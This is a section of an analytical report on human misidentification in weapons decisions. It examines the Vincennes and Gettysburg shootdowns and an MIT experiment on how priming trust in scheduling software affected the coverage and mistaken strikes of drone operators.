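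Supervising several drones could instead increase a briefing's influence. An operator who divides a minute among four video feeds sees less of each truck, which lowers d′, and under the threshold rule, a briefing matters more when the evidence is weak. If a road again has 90 harmless contacts and 10 hostile ones, with equal payoffs and a false briefing that half are hostile, an operator with a good picture (d′ = 3) engages about 6 harmless contacts after the false briefing and 1 after a true one. An operator with a poor picture (d′ = 1) engages about 28 harmless contacts after the false briefing and hardly ever fires after a true one.

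These numbers assume that the operator follows the rule exactly, but reading "armed" on a screen shifted participants' decisions by only a fraction of what the rule predicts. Participants in these studies also had only one picture to look at, so they never had to decide which of several to check first. When an operator supervises several drones, a briefing that the enemy will come from the north could also affect where the operator looks, and leave them watching one drone while another proposes an attack.

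## Two US cruisers that shot down the wrong aircraft, in 1988 and 2024

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with about 290 people on board, over the Strait of Hormuz. In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter over the Red Sea. Both crews made real decisions to fire while expecting an enemy attack. Unlike in an experiment, nobody deliberately varied the crews' information, and each crew supervised one ship's weapons rather than a group of vehicles.

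### What Aegis leaves to its crew

Both ships used Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles and can track many aircraft at once. In 1988 it measured an aircraft's position, height and speed but could not identify its type. The crew had to work that out from the measurements, intelligence reports, radio calls and IFF (identification friend or foe), in which the ship sends a radio query and a device on the aircraft answers with a code. Airliners and military aircraft both send "Mode III" codes, but only military aircraft send "Mode II" codes.

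Crews can set Aegis to fire by itself at contacts that meet preset conditions, which puts the crew on the loop. On the Vincennes a human was in the loop, because no missile could launch until the captain had turned a firing key and several operators had pressed the right buttons in the right order. The operators struggled with this sequence. One asked for a guidance radar more than twenty times in about two minutes, and Aegis rejected each request because a colleague had not yet authorised it. These steps ensured that the crew meant to fire, but none checked whether the target was hostile.

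### What the Vincennes crew knew beforehand

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US military's inquiry. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings, along with comments by General George Crist, the regional commander, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

The Vincennes had joined the US force in the region six weeks earlier and had never been in combat. Its crew knew that an Iraqi jet had mistakenly attacked the US frigate Stark in May 1987. After that attack, new rules of engagement stressed that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. The crew also knew that during a sea battle in April 1988, Iranian fighters had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by airlines and the air force. In late June they learned that Iran had moved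 F-14 fighters there. They also received messages about efforts to adapt fighters for attacks on ships, pilots training for suicide missions, and a possible attack around the 4 July holiday. Crews had a standing order to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

It was sensible to pass on most of this, and a captain would have been foolish to ignore it. But the crew heard much less about airliners. Headquarters first sent its ships flight times on 28 June, and its introductory briefing covered civilian traffic only in general terms.

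An aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas on 3 July was more likely to be an airliner than an F-14. The timetable listed ten civilian flights that day, though some were probably stages of the same trip, while F-14s had flown one patrol a day for the previous eight days. But most of the airliners flew inland or along the coast, and only the Dubai flight was due to cross the Gulf. For an aircraft heading out over the water, the odds may have been closer to even, so the evidence from the next few minutes mattered more.

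### Seven minutes

That morning Iranian gunboats fired at the Vincennes's helicopter. At 06:43 GMT the Vincennes and the frigate Montgomery opened fire on a group of boats. Captain Will Rogers was following this fight on his screen when Flight 655 took off, 27 minutes late. At 06:50 a round jammed in one of the Vincennes's two main guns. The ship turned hard at 30 knots so that the other gun could fire, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre, where the crew ran the battle.

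Fogarty's team reconstructed the next minutes from the ship's data tapes, radio recordings and witnesses. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Time (GMT) | Distance | Altitude on the tapes | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 ft | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 | about 4,000 ft | First radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft | An operator reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14 |
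| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 ft | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the "F-14" turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 | about 10,000 ft | Rogers decides not to fire yet |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 ft | Operators report falling altitude |
| 06:54:05 | about 12 | about 12,400 ft | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 ft | The first missile hits |

Headquarters had no usable live data to check the identification, but it approved the plan at 06:51 and told the ship to warn the aircraft first. At about the same time, an officer behind Rogers jumped up and said the contact might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

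The F-14 report began with a real signal, probably sent by a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. The operator who checked identities had selected the airliner as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on the screen moved with the airliner, but the IFF panel was still set to receive replies from the area around the airport, because operators had to move that area by hand. Weather conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, and the panel showed a Mode II code that intelligence officers had linked to Iranian F-14s. The airliner sent only an ordinary Mode III code, which Aegis recorded correctly throughout. A second operator queried the aircraft again and received only Mode III, but it remained labeled as an F-14.

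The altitude error is harder to understand. The aircraft climbed until the missiles hit it, and the heights that operators read out in their radio warnings, 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet, matched the tapes. In some of the same warnings they called the aircraft an Iranian fighter. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept colleagues up to date on the air picture, began reporting that it was descending, and three others also believed that it was.

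Nobody established how long Rogers had been hearing that the aircraft was descending. Fogarty concluded that the heights passed to Rogers were correct until about 06:53:45, twenty seconds before he turned the key. But Crist wrote that the captain's air-warfare adviser was reporting a rapid descent during the last minute and forty seconds. The tapes do not show what Rogers and the two officers beside him had on their screens, because investigators could not recover which contacts the three had selected.

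### Scenario fulfilment

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why the witnesses' memories differed so much from the tapes. They attributed it to *scenario fulfilment*, in which people who are under stress and already convinced of what is happening may unconsciously reject or distort information that doesn't fit.

On this account, warnings about F-14s made an F-14 attack easy to imagine, and the stray Mode II code convinced the coordinator that one had begun. An attacking fighter might well dive and speed up, so he perceived and reported a dive. He also thought his supervisor was weak and inexperienced, and began to take the lead, speaking whenever the crowded voice circuit was free. Towards the end he was reportedly yelling. The captain's air-warfare adviser repeated the reports to Rogers without checking the altitude readout on the console in front of him. The adviser later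 testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he had reacted to people he trusted.

This goes beyond the shift in response criterion in the shooting experiments, because the Vincennes's consoles showed the number clearly. If the diagnosis is right, expectation impaired the crew's perception, the first level of situation awareness, and so lowered their sensitivity as well as their threshold.

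The evidence for the diagnosis is weaker than its fame suggests. The two specialists arrived after the hearings had ended, and nobody can test what the crew would have done without the intelligence warnings. Fogarty also considered ordinary mistakes, such as that the coordinator may have confused range with altitude on his readout, or called out only ranges, which others took for altitudes. An approaching aircraft's range always falls, so "eleven, ten, nine" would sound like a descent in thousands of feet. Another crew member remembered seeing an altitude of 7,800 feet at a range of six miles. The airliner did briefly match that reading, but about half a minute after the missiles had struck, as it fell into the sea.

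Even so, a slip doesn't explain why nobody challenged it, and expectation was probably part of the reason. The error also lasted well beyond the battle. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe first announced that the aircraft had been diving outside its air corridor, when it had actually been climbing inside it.

### Design, haste, the captain and the map

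The displays made such mistakes easier. The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers watched could not show altitude. A small readout on each console gave only the current altitude, so operators had to remember earlier values to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Fogarty recommended adding an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the IFF listening area follow the selected aircraft. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported leaked findings that blamed the operators, but the IFF mistake came from both an operator and a badly designed panel. Design is a weaker excuse for the air-warfare adviser, who did not look at the correct altitude displayed in front of him.

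The crew had about seven minutes between first detecting the aircraft and deciding to fire, and Rogers knew of it for about four of them. His missiles also became less effective once the aircraft was within ten miles. This severe time pressure explains why the crew left contradictions unresolved. However, haste alone should produce errors in both directions, and the crew's important errors all made the aircraft look more like an attacking fighter.

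Military Wiki's *Iran Air Flight 655* notes that some analysts have called the US commanders reckless and aggressive. The strongest evidence for this is that the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the gunfight, although the rules permitted this in pursuit of an attacker that was still a threat. Captain Rogers seems to have been more restrained towards the aircraft. He asked headquarters for approval, and at 20 miles he held fire although his adviser wanted to shoot. It is unclear whether he needed to press the fight against the boats, which took up most of his attention. The military may not be the best judge of its own captain on that point, and its inquiry had no access to the flight recorder or the wreckage.

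Fogarty found no negligence, and Crowe and Carlucci ruled out disciplinary action. A second released copy of the papers, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), includes Carlucci's instruction to withdraw an administrative censure of one person, whose name is redacted.

At the end, the Vincennes was a mile from the centre line of the twenty-mile-wide airway, so an airliner on a normal flight to Dubai would head almost straight at it. Flight 655 was a little over three miles from the centre line. Rogers had seen airliners keep to the middle, so he took the distance as a warning sign.

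Two operators on the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, thought that the aircraft was an airliner, and their captain judged it no threat after seeing a height of 11,000 feet. Officers on the Sides had heard the Vincennes announce an F-14, so that report alone was not enough to make people see an attack. But the Sides, unlike the Vincennes, was not in the gunfight, and the aircraft was not flying towards it.

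Several of the signs that worried Rogers were poor evidence. He put weight on the aircraft's silence, but the introductory briefing had told crews that neither Iranians nor airliners would answer on the military distress frequency. Silence there was about as likely from an airliner as from a fighter, so under the threshold rule it should have had almost no effect on his decision. Silence on the civilian distress frequency was better evidence, but an airline pilot busy with take-off and two control centres was probably not monitoring that frequency. The absence of radar signals was also weak evidence, because F-14s could fly with their radar off and the ship was unlikely to detect an airliner's weather radar at that angle. Altitude was much more informative. Fogarty called it one of the most useful indicators that an aircraft was not hostile, but the crew thought this aircraft was descending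 when it was climbing.

The senior officers disagreed about whether correct information would have saved the airliner. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information that Aegis generated. Crist thought that the last report of a dive may have been pivotal. Crowe thought that the altitude reports probably did not settle the matter, because even without the F-14 label the aircraft would have been an assumed enemy flying toward the ship. If Crowe was right, the standing order to treat every aircraft from Iran as a presumed enemy had already made the shootdown much more likely before anyone misread a number. Crist had that order corrected afterwards.

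### The Gettysburg

At 23:25 GMT on 21 December 2024 (early on 22 December in the Red Sea), the Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The crew of the first ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), a detailed account of the Navy's 152-page investigation, reports that the cruiser also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

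The Gettysburg's crew had good reason to expect missiles. Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times since October 2023. That evening the carrier group had struck Houthi targets, and the Houthis retaliated sooner than expected. A US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* said the group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and that there were reports of more drones in the air. The crew mistook the returning jet for another cruise missile.

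Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and failed for about three hours that evening. The IFF system kept breaking down, sometimes showing stale data and sometimes leaving out the replies that mark friendly military aircraft. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the operators on duty did not know the IFF system wasn't working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar.

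A broken IFF system is dangerous mainly when nobody knows it is broken. Suppose, for illustration, that a working system gets a reply from 99 friendly aircraft in 100 and never from a missile. Silence is then 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft, which is strong evidence of an attack. If the system misses half of all replies, silence is only about twice as likely from a missile. The screen looks the same in both cases, so operators can't judge what an unanswered query means unless they know how well the system is working.

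Commanders had given strike aircraft the job of defending the ships, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, so much that he called his superiors. Later the crew also wrongly believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Much like a false briefing, this belief left hostile contacts as the only obvious explanation for anything still flying towards the ships. Investigators concluded that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. They had no SAGAT scores, so they inferred this afterwards from what he did and what he could have known.

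There were clues that the targets were friendly. The carrier group's military lawyer noticed "blue tracks", the marking for friendly aircraft, on a contact that others had identified as a cruise missile. Then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The group's battle watch captain was effectively a human on the loop, able to stop an attack by other people, but was too slow, taking almost five minutes to order a cease-fire. The Gettysburg had fired both missiles within about a minute, so even a quick order might not have protected the second jet.

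U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) names three contributing causes: too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a crew that did not speak up forcefully enough. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. According to Breaking Defense (2025), investigators also found that people throughout the chain of command had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The Navy relieved Hodges of command in January 2025 and has since spent more than $55 million correcting problems with Aegis. It has also found that the fault between Aegis and IFF affected other ships.

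### Trusting colleagues, trusting equipment

Wills, an analyst whom the American Homefront Project (2025) interviewed before the Navy published its findings, compared the two shoot-downs. He said that the Vincennes's crew thought they were watching a descending F-14, and that a screen "can sometimes be deceptive". The remark about screens fits the Gettysburg better, because the Vincennes's consoles showed the aircraft climbing. The Vincennes crew's main failure was not believing, or not reading, their consoles.

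Apart from the stray IFF code, the Vincennes's machines supplied correct information, and no software mislabelled the airliner, whereas software did mislabel aircraft in the Patriot missile battery incidents of 2003. The crew trusted the warnings and each other too much and the computer too little, which is close to the opposite of automation bias. The Gettysburg's operators trusted their equipment too much. They wrongly assumed that IFF and Link 16 were working, so they treated missing information as evidence. Expectations about the enemy contributed in both cases, but on the Gettysburg, expectations about the equipment did too.

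Trusting the console over colleagues would therefore have been good advice on the Vincennes but bad advice on the Gettysburg. Both crews would have done better to ask whether they would see the same information if the aircraft were friendly. The Gettysburg's crew also needed to ask whether the device supplying that information was working.

The two inquiries also judged the captains by different standards, which may partly explain why their verdicts differed. Fogarty judged Rogers by the information Rogers had and used, and found his decision prudent. The later investigators judged Hodges by all the information available to him, and found his decision to fire wrong.

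### The decisions nobody investigated

Both inquiries were held because a ship had shot down the wrong aircraft, so they can't show how often the same expectations led to correct decisions. On the night of the Gettysburg's mistake, the carrier group also shot down four real missiles and drones, so people who expected an attack were right to expect one. The inquiries also don't cover failures to fire on a real attacker, as when the Stark's crew held fire on the jet that attacked them in 1987. That failure was on the minds of the people in the Vincennes's combat information centre.

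According to the Department of Defense report, US ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times in the month before the shootdown. Of these challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners. A crew that assumed a challenged aircraft was military would have been right at least five times in six. But crews chose which aircraft to challenge, and usually ignored the many airliners that looked routine. The figures also cover radio calls rather than decisions to fire, and don't show how often a crew briefly mistook an airliner for an F-14 and then corrected the mistake.

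Navies could study misidentification without waiting for another mistaken shootdown. Aegis recorded the Vincennes's contacts second by second, along with many of the operators' actions. Investigators could use such recordings from uneventful days to compare how crews identified each aircraft with what it turned out to be. They could then measure how often crews were wrong, how long each error lasted, and whether a recent warning about the enemy made errors more likely.

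## The MIT experiment on priming operators of four unmanned vehicles

An experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) resembles the supervision of several drones more closely than the shooting experiments or the cases of the two cruisers do. Forty-eight people each supervised four simulated vehicles, one of them armed, and decided which targets to destroy. Clare's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (2013), describes the experiment in full. Clare, Cummings and Repenning published the main findings in *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (2015).

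Operators in the experiment supervised several vehicles and made simulated decisions to fire. The experiment varied what they heard about the software that planned the vehicles' work and about their own performance, but not what they heard about the enemy.

### Four vehicles and ten targets

The simulator, called OPS-USERS, showed a map of land and water on which tanks and boats moved slowly. Four uncrewed vehicles searched for them: a fixed-wing drone, a rotary-wing drone, a boat and a drone armed with missiles. The vehicles steered themselves. A program called the automated scheduler divided the tasks among them and proposed a new schedule whenever it found a better one. The operator could accept, change or refuse each proposal.

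When a vehicle detected a target, the operator looked at the sensor picture, labelled the target hostile, friendly or unknown, and gave it a priority. The vehicles then tracked hostile targets until the operator approved a missile launch. The human was in the loop because the software could not label a target or fire by itself. The sensors never missed a target or reported one that wasn't there, so the operator's job was much easier than it would be in the field, where an operator might have to identify a truck on a dark road.

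Each mission lasted 20 minutes and had ten targets: three friendly, three hostile and four unknown. Chat messages from a "Command Center" later identified two of the unknown targets as hostile and two as friendly, giving their positions on the map. The operator had to find each target's symbol and correct its label. All operators received these messages, which were accurate.

The rules of engagement also arrived by chat and changed every five minutes:

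| Minute | Orders |
|---|---|
| 0 | Search as much of the area as possible; tracking is a low priority; destroy nothing |
| 5 | Search the two southern quarters, then track known targets; destroy nothing |
| 10 | Track all targets closely, then save fuel, then destroy hostile targets |
| 15 | Destroy all hostile targets |

Operators therefore had to hold fire for the first half of the mission. The software did not enforce the ban, so an operator who had missed the message could approve a strike in the seventh minute. Clare counted a strike as mistaken if it broke the ban or destroyed a friendly target.

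The participants were students and researchers at MIT, 35 men and 13 women, with an average age of 23. They earned $10 an hour, and the best performer won a $100 gift card. They knew that obeying the rules of engagement counted towards the prize, so a wrong strike could at most slightly reduce their chance of winning it.

Only five of the participants had served in the military. These five trusted the scheduler less than the others did at the end, with an average of 0.8 against 14.3 on a scale from −28 to 44. Five people are too few to establish that soldiers are more suspicious of such software than students are, though that may well be true.

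### Praise, complaints and a red line

After a tutorial, 16 participants read a passage of favourable comments about the scheduler, 16 read unfavourable ones, and 16 read neither. Each passage contained one statistic and six quotations from people who had used the simulator in an earlier experiment. One wrote that the scheduler "was very fast", and another that it "makes some obviously poor decisions".

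All the quotations were real, and Clare changed only which of them people saw, so the passages gave information about the machine with a good deal of framing mixed in. They also covered different things. The favourable passage mostly praised the system for being quick and easy to use, whereas the unfavourable one criticised the plans and described users who wished they could assign vehicles themselves. People who read the complaints therefore learned that the scheduler sometimes needed overruling.

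During the missions, a graph showed how much of the map the vehicles had searched, alongside a red line. Participants were told that the line showed the average for previous users. In fact, half of them saw the average for a low-scoring group, which ended at 53.2% of the map, and the other half saw the average for a high-scoring group, which ended at 76.6%. In one of each participant's two missions, the graph also ran two minutes late.

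None of this gave operators a reason to think that a particular boat was hostile. A complaint about scheduling is not evidence about who is on the water, in the way that a dispatcher's word "gun" is evidence about the man in the garden. Sensible operators would therefore have used the same response criterion in every group. This makes the experiment a poor guide to the effect of briefings about the enemy, but any effect on strikes more surprising.

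### Why less trust was supposed to help

The scheduler made good but not optimal plans. It planned only a short way ahead, so the vehicles could neglect a far corner of the map. Operators could correct this by placing a *search task*, an instruction to look in a particular spot, and then asking for a new schedule.

In the earlier experiment, 30 people flew 60 missions. In the missions that covered the most ground, operators placed more search tasks, asked for new schedules more often and spent less time studying each one. They were also less satisfied with the scheduler's plans. Clare treated satisfaction as a stand-in for trust and concluded that the better operators had realised earlier that the scheduler needed help. But operators gave these ratings after the mission, and a skilled operator might search well for other reasons and notice more of the scheduler's mistakes while doing so.

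Clare built the idea into a computer model of an operator and the four vehicles. It divides the map into 4,150 cells. Left to themselves, the vehicles search 2.9 new cells a second at first, and the operator adds or subtracts *h* cells a second. As the unsearched area shrinks, progress slows in proportion. If *h* stays constant, the share of the map searched after *t* seconds works out as

**1 − e^(−(2.9 + *h*) × *t* ÷ 4,150)**

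For a 1,200-second mission in which the operator contributes nothing, this gives about 57%, close to the 56.2% in a trial run where the operator accepted every plan and placed no search tasks. With the largest contribution the model allows, two cells a second, the result is 76%.

The simulated operator places more search tasks as trust in the scheduler falls, from about two every two minutes at full trust to about seven at zero trust. The operator expects a certain rate of progress and perceives the actual rate after a delay. If progress is disappointing, trust declines over several minutes. Someone who trusts the scheduler less at the start therefore begins to help sooner, which matters because the mission lasts only 20 minutes.

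Trust can also be too low. Once operators are busy more than about 70% of the time, the model sharply reduces the value of their interventions. The best starting level of trust was between 25% and 50%. In the model, the average operator from the earlier experiment started at 88%. Clare obtained this figure by fitting the model to operators' behavior, not by asking them.

To make predictions, Clare looked up how the writers of the quotations had rated the scheduler's plans. Those who complained had rated them 23% below the average, and those who praised the scheduler had rated them 12% above. Clare assumed that reading the quotations would shift operators' initial trust by the same percentages, which was little more than a guess. With these starting levels, the model predicted that operators would search 68.6% of the map after reading the complaints, 62.7% after no quotations and 60.3% after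 the praise.

The model probably exaggerates how much trust in the scheduler reduces coverage. It predicts that an operator who trusted the scheduler completely throughout would place so few search tasks that coverage would fall to about 47%, but the operator in the trial run placed none and still reached 56.2%. The predicted coverage with a few search tasks is therefore lower than the actual coverage with none, perhaps because the model was fitted to people who were also doing badly for other reasons.

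### Trust changed, but coverage did not

The results for all 48 participants looked very different from the prediction. The figures below are averages over the 32 missions in each group, except for the ratings before the missions.

| Measure | After complaints | No quotations | After praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted share of map searched | 68.6% | 62.7% | 60.3% |
| Actual share of map searched | 62.9% | 63.7% | 62.4% |
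| Trust before the missions (1 to 7) | 5.1 | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| Trust during the missions (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Share of time busy | 47.8% | 46.7% | 44.8% |
| Unknown targets correctly relabelled | 60.9% | 59.9% | 65.1% |
| Hostile targets correctly destroyed (of 5) | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Mistaken strikes per mission | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Praise clearly raised trust. Participants who had read it gave ratings about 14% higher than those who had read nothing, and the difference lasted through the missions. The complaints lowered trust by only about 6% before the missions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants may have already become a little sceptical while practising with the scheduler, or the quotations may have been too mild.

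Coverage was almost identical in the three groups. The complaints had a weaker effect on trust than Clare had assumed, so the gap between the groups should have been smaller than predicted. The results rule out the predicted gap of eight percentage points between the complaint and praise groups, but not a gap of three or four points. The model might therefore still be roughly right about trust, although the results for the participants as a whole don't support this.

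Operators also rated their trust in a pop-up window every two minutes. On average, it fell during the missions. Operators kept expecting more than they thought they were getting, and the difference grew to about 10%. In written comments, 42% said that their trust had fallen and 17% that it had risen, while others reported both or neither. Several lost trust when the scheduler left a task unassigned or sent a vehicle somewhere that made no sense to them. They may sometimes have been wrong, since the scheduler accounted for things they could overlook, such as fuel.

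Clare compared the missions with the highest and lowest coverage. Operators in the best missions started with less trust and stayed at that level, while trust in the worst missions started higher and fell to about the same level. Clare read this as support for the model, because the weaker operators seemed to have learned the scheduler's limits too late. But good operators may simply be quicker to see flaws, which is also a problem with the ratings in the earlier experiment. Randomly assigning different quotations to operators is a much better test, and this priming raised trust without reducing coverage.

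Clare also concluded that priming wears off, because a longer questionnaire at the end found no significant difference in trust between the groups. This is possible, but the average scores were still in the same order, at 9.3 after complaints, 14.1 after no priming and 15.3 after praise. With only 16 people in each group and scores that varied widely, a lasting difference could easily have gone undetected.

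### More mistaken strikes after the complaints

The quotations did seem to affect how often operators made mistaken strikes. Operators who had read the complaints made a mistaken strike in 11 of their 32 missions, compared with 3 of 64 for everyone else.

Clare's statistical test puts the probability of a difference this large arising by chance at about one in a thousand, but it treats the missions as independent. Each person flew two, so as few as six people may have been responsible for the 11 missions. In the least favourable case, six of the 16 people who had read the complaints and three of the other 32 made a mistake, a difference that would arise by chance about four times in a hundred. Clare also compared the groups on 24 measures, so one or two differences of that size would be unsurprising. The result is probably not due to chance alone, but the experiment needs repeating.

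Clare also does not report how many of the mistakes were strikes on friendly targets and how many were early strikes. Only strikes on friendly targets are false engagements in the ordinary sense. An operator who strikes a hostile boat too early breaks an order, which may be serious, but has identified the boat correctly.

The averages weakly suggest that early strikes were common. Counting both mistaken and correct strikes, the three groups destroyed about 3.4, 3.2 and 3.5 targets per mission, so people who had read the complaints did not fire noticeably more often overall. They may have destroyed some of the same hostile targets as the other groups, but before the rules allowed it. If instead most of their mistakes were strikes on friendly targets, they destroyed more friendly targets and slightly fewer hostile ones, which would suggest lower sensitivity rather than a lower response criterion.

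Clare considers three explanations. People who had read the complaints may have been frustrated and ignored the rules, or they may have expected to do badly and stopped trying. The explanation Clare prefers is that they had less attention to spare, and so missed the order to hold fire or gave a target the wrong label. The main evidence is how fast they answered questions in the chat window:

| Average time to answer | After complaints | No quotations | After praise |
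|---|---|---|---|
| Question in the fifth minute | 19.8 s | 13.9 s | 12.3 s |
| Question in the eleventh minute | 26.9 s | 27.4 s | 18.4 s |

The slow answers in the fifth minute fit the overload explanation. However, people who had read no quotations were just as slow in the eleventh minute, and they made few mistaken strikes. The messages about the unknown targets came through the same chat window, and the complaint group acted on them as accurately as the group without quotations. The complaint group was also not significantly busier and did not rate its workload significantly higher. If overload caused its mistaken strikes, it did so without changing most other signs of overload.

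Another possibility is that the complaints encouraged people to act on their own judgement. Someone who has just read that the scheduler makes poor decisions may become more willing to intervene in general, including by approving a strike. The experiment did not test this directly. It would be worth testing because, if true, it would mean that a warning about one part of a system can affect how people use another part that works well.

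Researchers could also use the simulator to test how information about the enemy affects operators' decisions to fire. Half of the unknown targets were hostile, so they could tell some operators that most unknown boats in the area were hostile and others that most were fishing boats. Counting early strikes separately from strikes on friendly targets would then show whether the briefing changed which targets operators fired on.

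### A discouraging line and a late graph

The high red line was meant to make operators think the system was falling short, so that they would trust the scheduler less and intervene more. Clare predicted that operators who saw the high line would search 67.5% of the map, against 62.7% for those who saw the low line. The two groups actually searched 63.2% and 62.8%, respectively.

The high line made people feel that they were doing badly. In their comments, 79% of those who saw it wrote about pressure or frustration, compared with 13% of those who saw the low line. One wrote that they "gave up trying to use" the graph. But the people who saw the high line did not trust the scheduler significantly less or intervene more. The line lowered their expectations instead of raising them, and their confidence after the missions averaged 2.0 out of 5, compared with 2.9 in the other group.

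The high line was achievable, but it was the average of only the 11 best of the 60 earlier missions. Telling people that this was the ordinary standard probably persuaded many of them that they could do little about their poor results, though it did not increase the number of mistaken strikes. A commander who wants operators to monitor their software more closely should probably not do it by making them feel incompetent.

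Operators relabelled 71.4% of the unknown targets correctly when the graph was up to date and 52.6% when it was two minutes late, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. With four unknown targets per mission, the difference amounts to less than one target. Clare found no clear reason for it, and the graph gave no information about the targets' identity. Operators with the late graph destroyed about as many hostile targets as those with the up-to-date graph and made no more mistaken strikes, although a hostile target that keeps its "unknown" label should be harder to attack.

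Clare expected late feedback to reduce coverage slightly, but reports no significant effect. Yet average coverage was 65.1% when the graph appeared late and 60.8% when it appeared promptly. In a simple comparison, a gap this large would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred if the timing had no effect. Clare's test adjusted for scores on a questionnaire about how people monitor their own learning. Depending on how the software handled those scores, the test may have estimated the effect of timing for a person who scored zero, although nobody scored below 141.

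If the difference is real, it may be because operators who couldn't see their recent progress kept searching for longer and paid less attention to known targets, including the ones they were supposed to relabel. Operators also tracked known targets for less of the time when the graph was late (85.8% versus 90.0%), and a vehicle exploring a new area can't stay with a boat it has already found. Situation awareness of the search and of the targets could then change in opposite directions, which would not be visible in a single overall score.

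### The gamers

The experiment's best-known result concerns the 18 participants who played video games at least once a week. Clare examined this group after finding no effect of the quotations on coverage overall. Gamers who had read the complaints searched 66.0% of the map, compared with 59.6% for those who had read the praise. Both the thesis and the later paper report this as an improvement of about 10%.

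The gamers also behaved as the model predicted. They placed more search tasks and asked for new schedules more often after the complaints than after the praise, apparently without becoming busier. This makes the result more believable than a difference in coverage alone would.

But the comparison involves only five people who had read the complaints and six who had read the praise. Chance would produce a difference this large about 9% of the time, even if each mission is counted as a separate observation, which overstates the evidence. Among gamers who saw the low red line, the figure falls to just under 5%, but that compares only four people with four others. Clare had not predicted that gamers would respond differently, and looked at them partly because gaming turned out to be linked to how busy people were. Dividing 48 people in enough ways will often produce an effect in at least one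 comparison by chance.

Clare points out that the model's predictions for the gamers fall within one standard error of the results. But with groups this small, a standard error is nearly three percentage points, so the prediction of 68.6% is only just close enough to the result of 66.0%. Most of the plausible alternatives to the model would also have met this criterion.

The 30 non-gamers searched about 61.5% of the map after the complaints and 64.1% after the praise, as calculated from the averages for the whole groups and for the gamers. The model predicts the opposite, though the difference is probably noise. If lower trust helped the gamers, there must be a reason it did not help the non-gamers. Clare suggests that gamers tend to trust automation too much, or that games have taught them how to take control when it performs worse than they expected.

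Gamers did start with more trust in the scheduler. *Video Game Experience And Gender As Predictors Of Performance And Stress* (Lin, Wohleber and colleagues, 2015) also found that gamers supervising several simulated drones trusted the automation more in demanding conditions. But this was not necessarily over-trust, because gamers as a group seem to have lost nothing by trusting the scheduler more in Clare's experiment. How often people played games was unrelated to how much of the map they searched, and those who played more tracked targets slightly better and used the controls faster.

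*Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* reports in its abstract that priming had "a substantial impact on system performance" and suggests priming gamers during training and regularly during missions. The abstract omits that coverage was the same for the participants as a whole and that most of the mistaken strikes came after the complaints. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, passed on a similar suggestion that trainers identify recruits who trust automation too much or too little and prime them accordingly.

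This advice is premature for people who control weapons. Clare found no significant link between the quotations and mistaken strikes among gamers, but that test covered only the five missions in which a gamer had made such a mistake, far too few to reveal a link. Recruits given the unfavourable quotations might search a few percentage points more of the map but, if the result for all 48 participants holds up, they would also make more mistaken strikes.

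## Experiments on telling operators how reliable a machine is and how it reasons

Operators in the MIT experiment read other people's opinions of their software. Engineers can give operators more exact information, such as how often a machine is right or why it proposes a particular plan. Experiments on this kind of information rarely resemble the supervision of several armed drones. Participants who decided whether to shoot had one weapon and at most one vehicle, while those who supervised several vehicles approved plans or reported sightings instead of firing. None of the experiments varied a briefing about the enemy.

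### Why "unknown" does not mean "enemy"

An identification aid for infantry works much like the IFF system on a ship. A device on the rifle sends a query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. The aid reports "friend" if it receives an answer and "unknown" if it doesn't. "Unknown" can therefore mean an enemy or a civilian, neither of whom carries a transponder, or a friendly soldier whose transponder has a dead battery.

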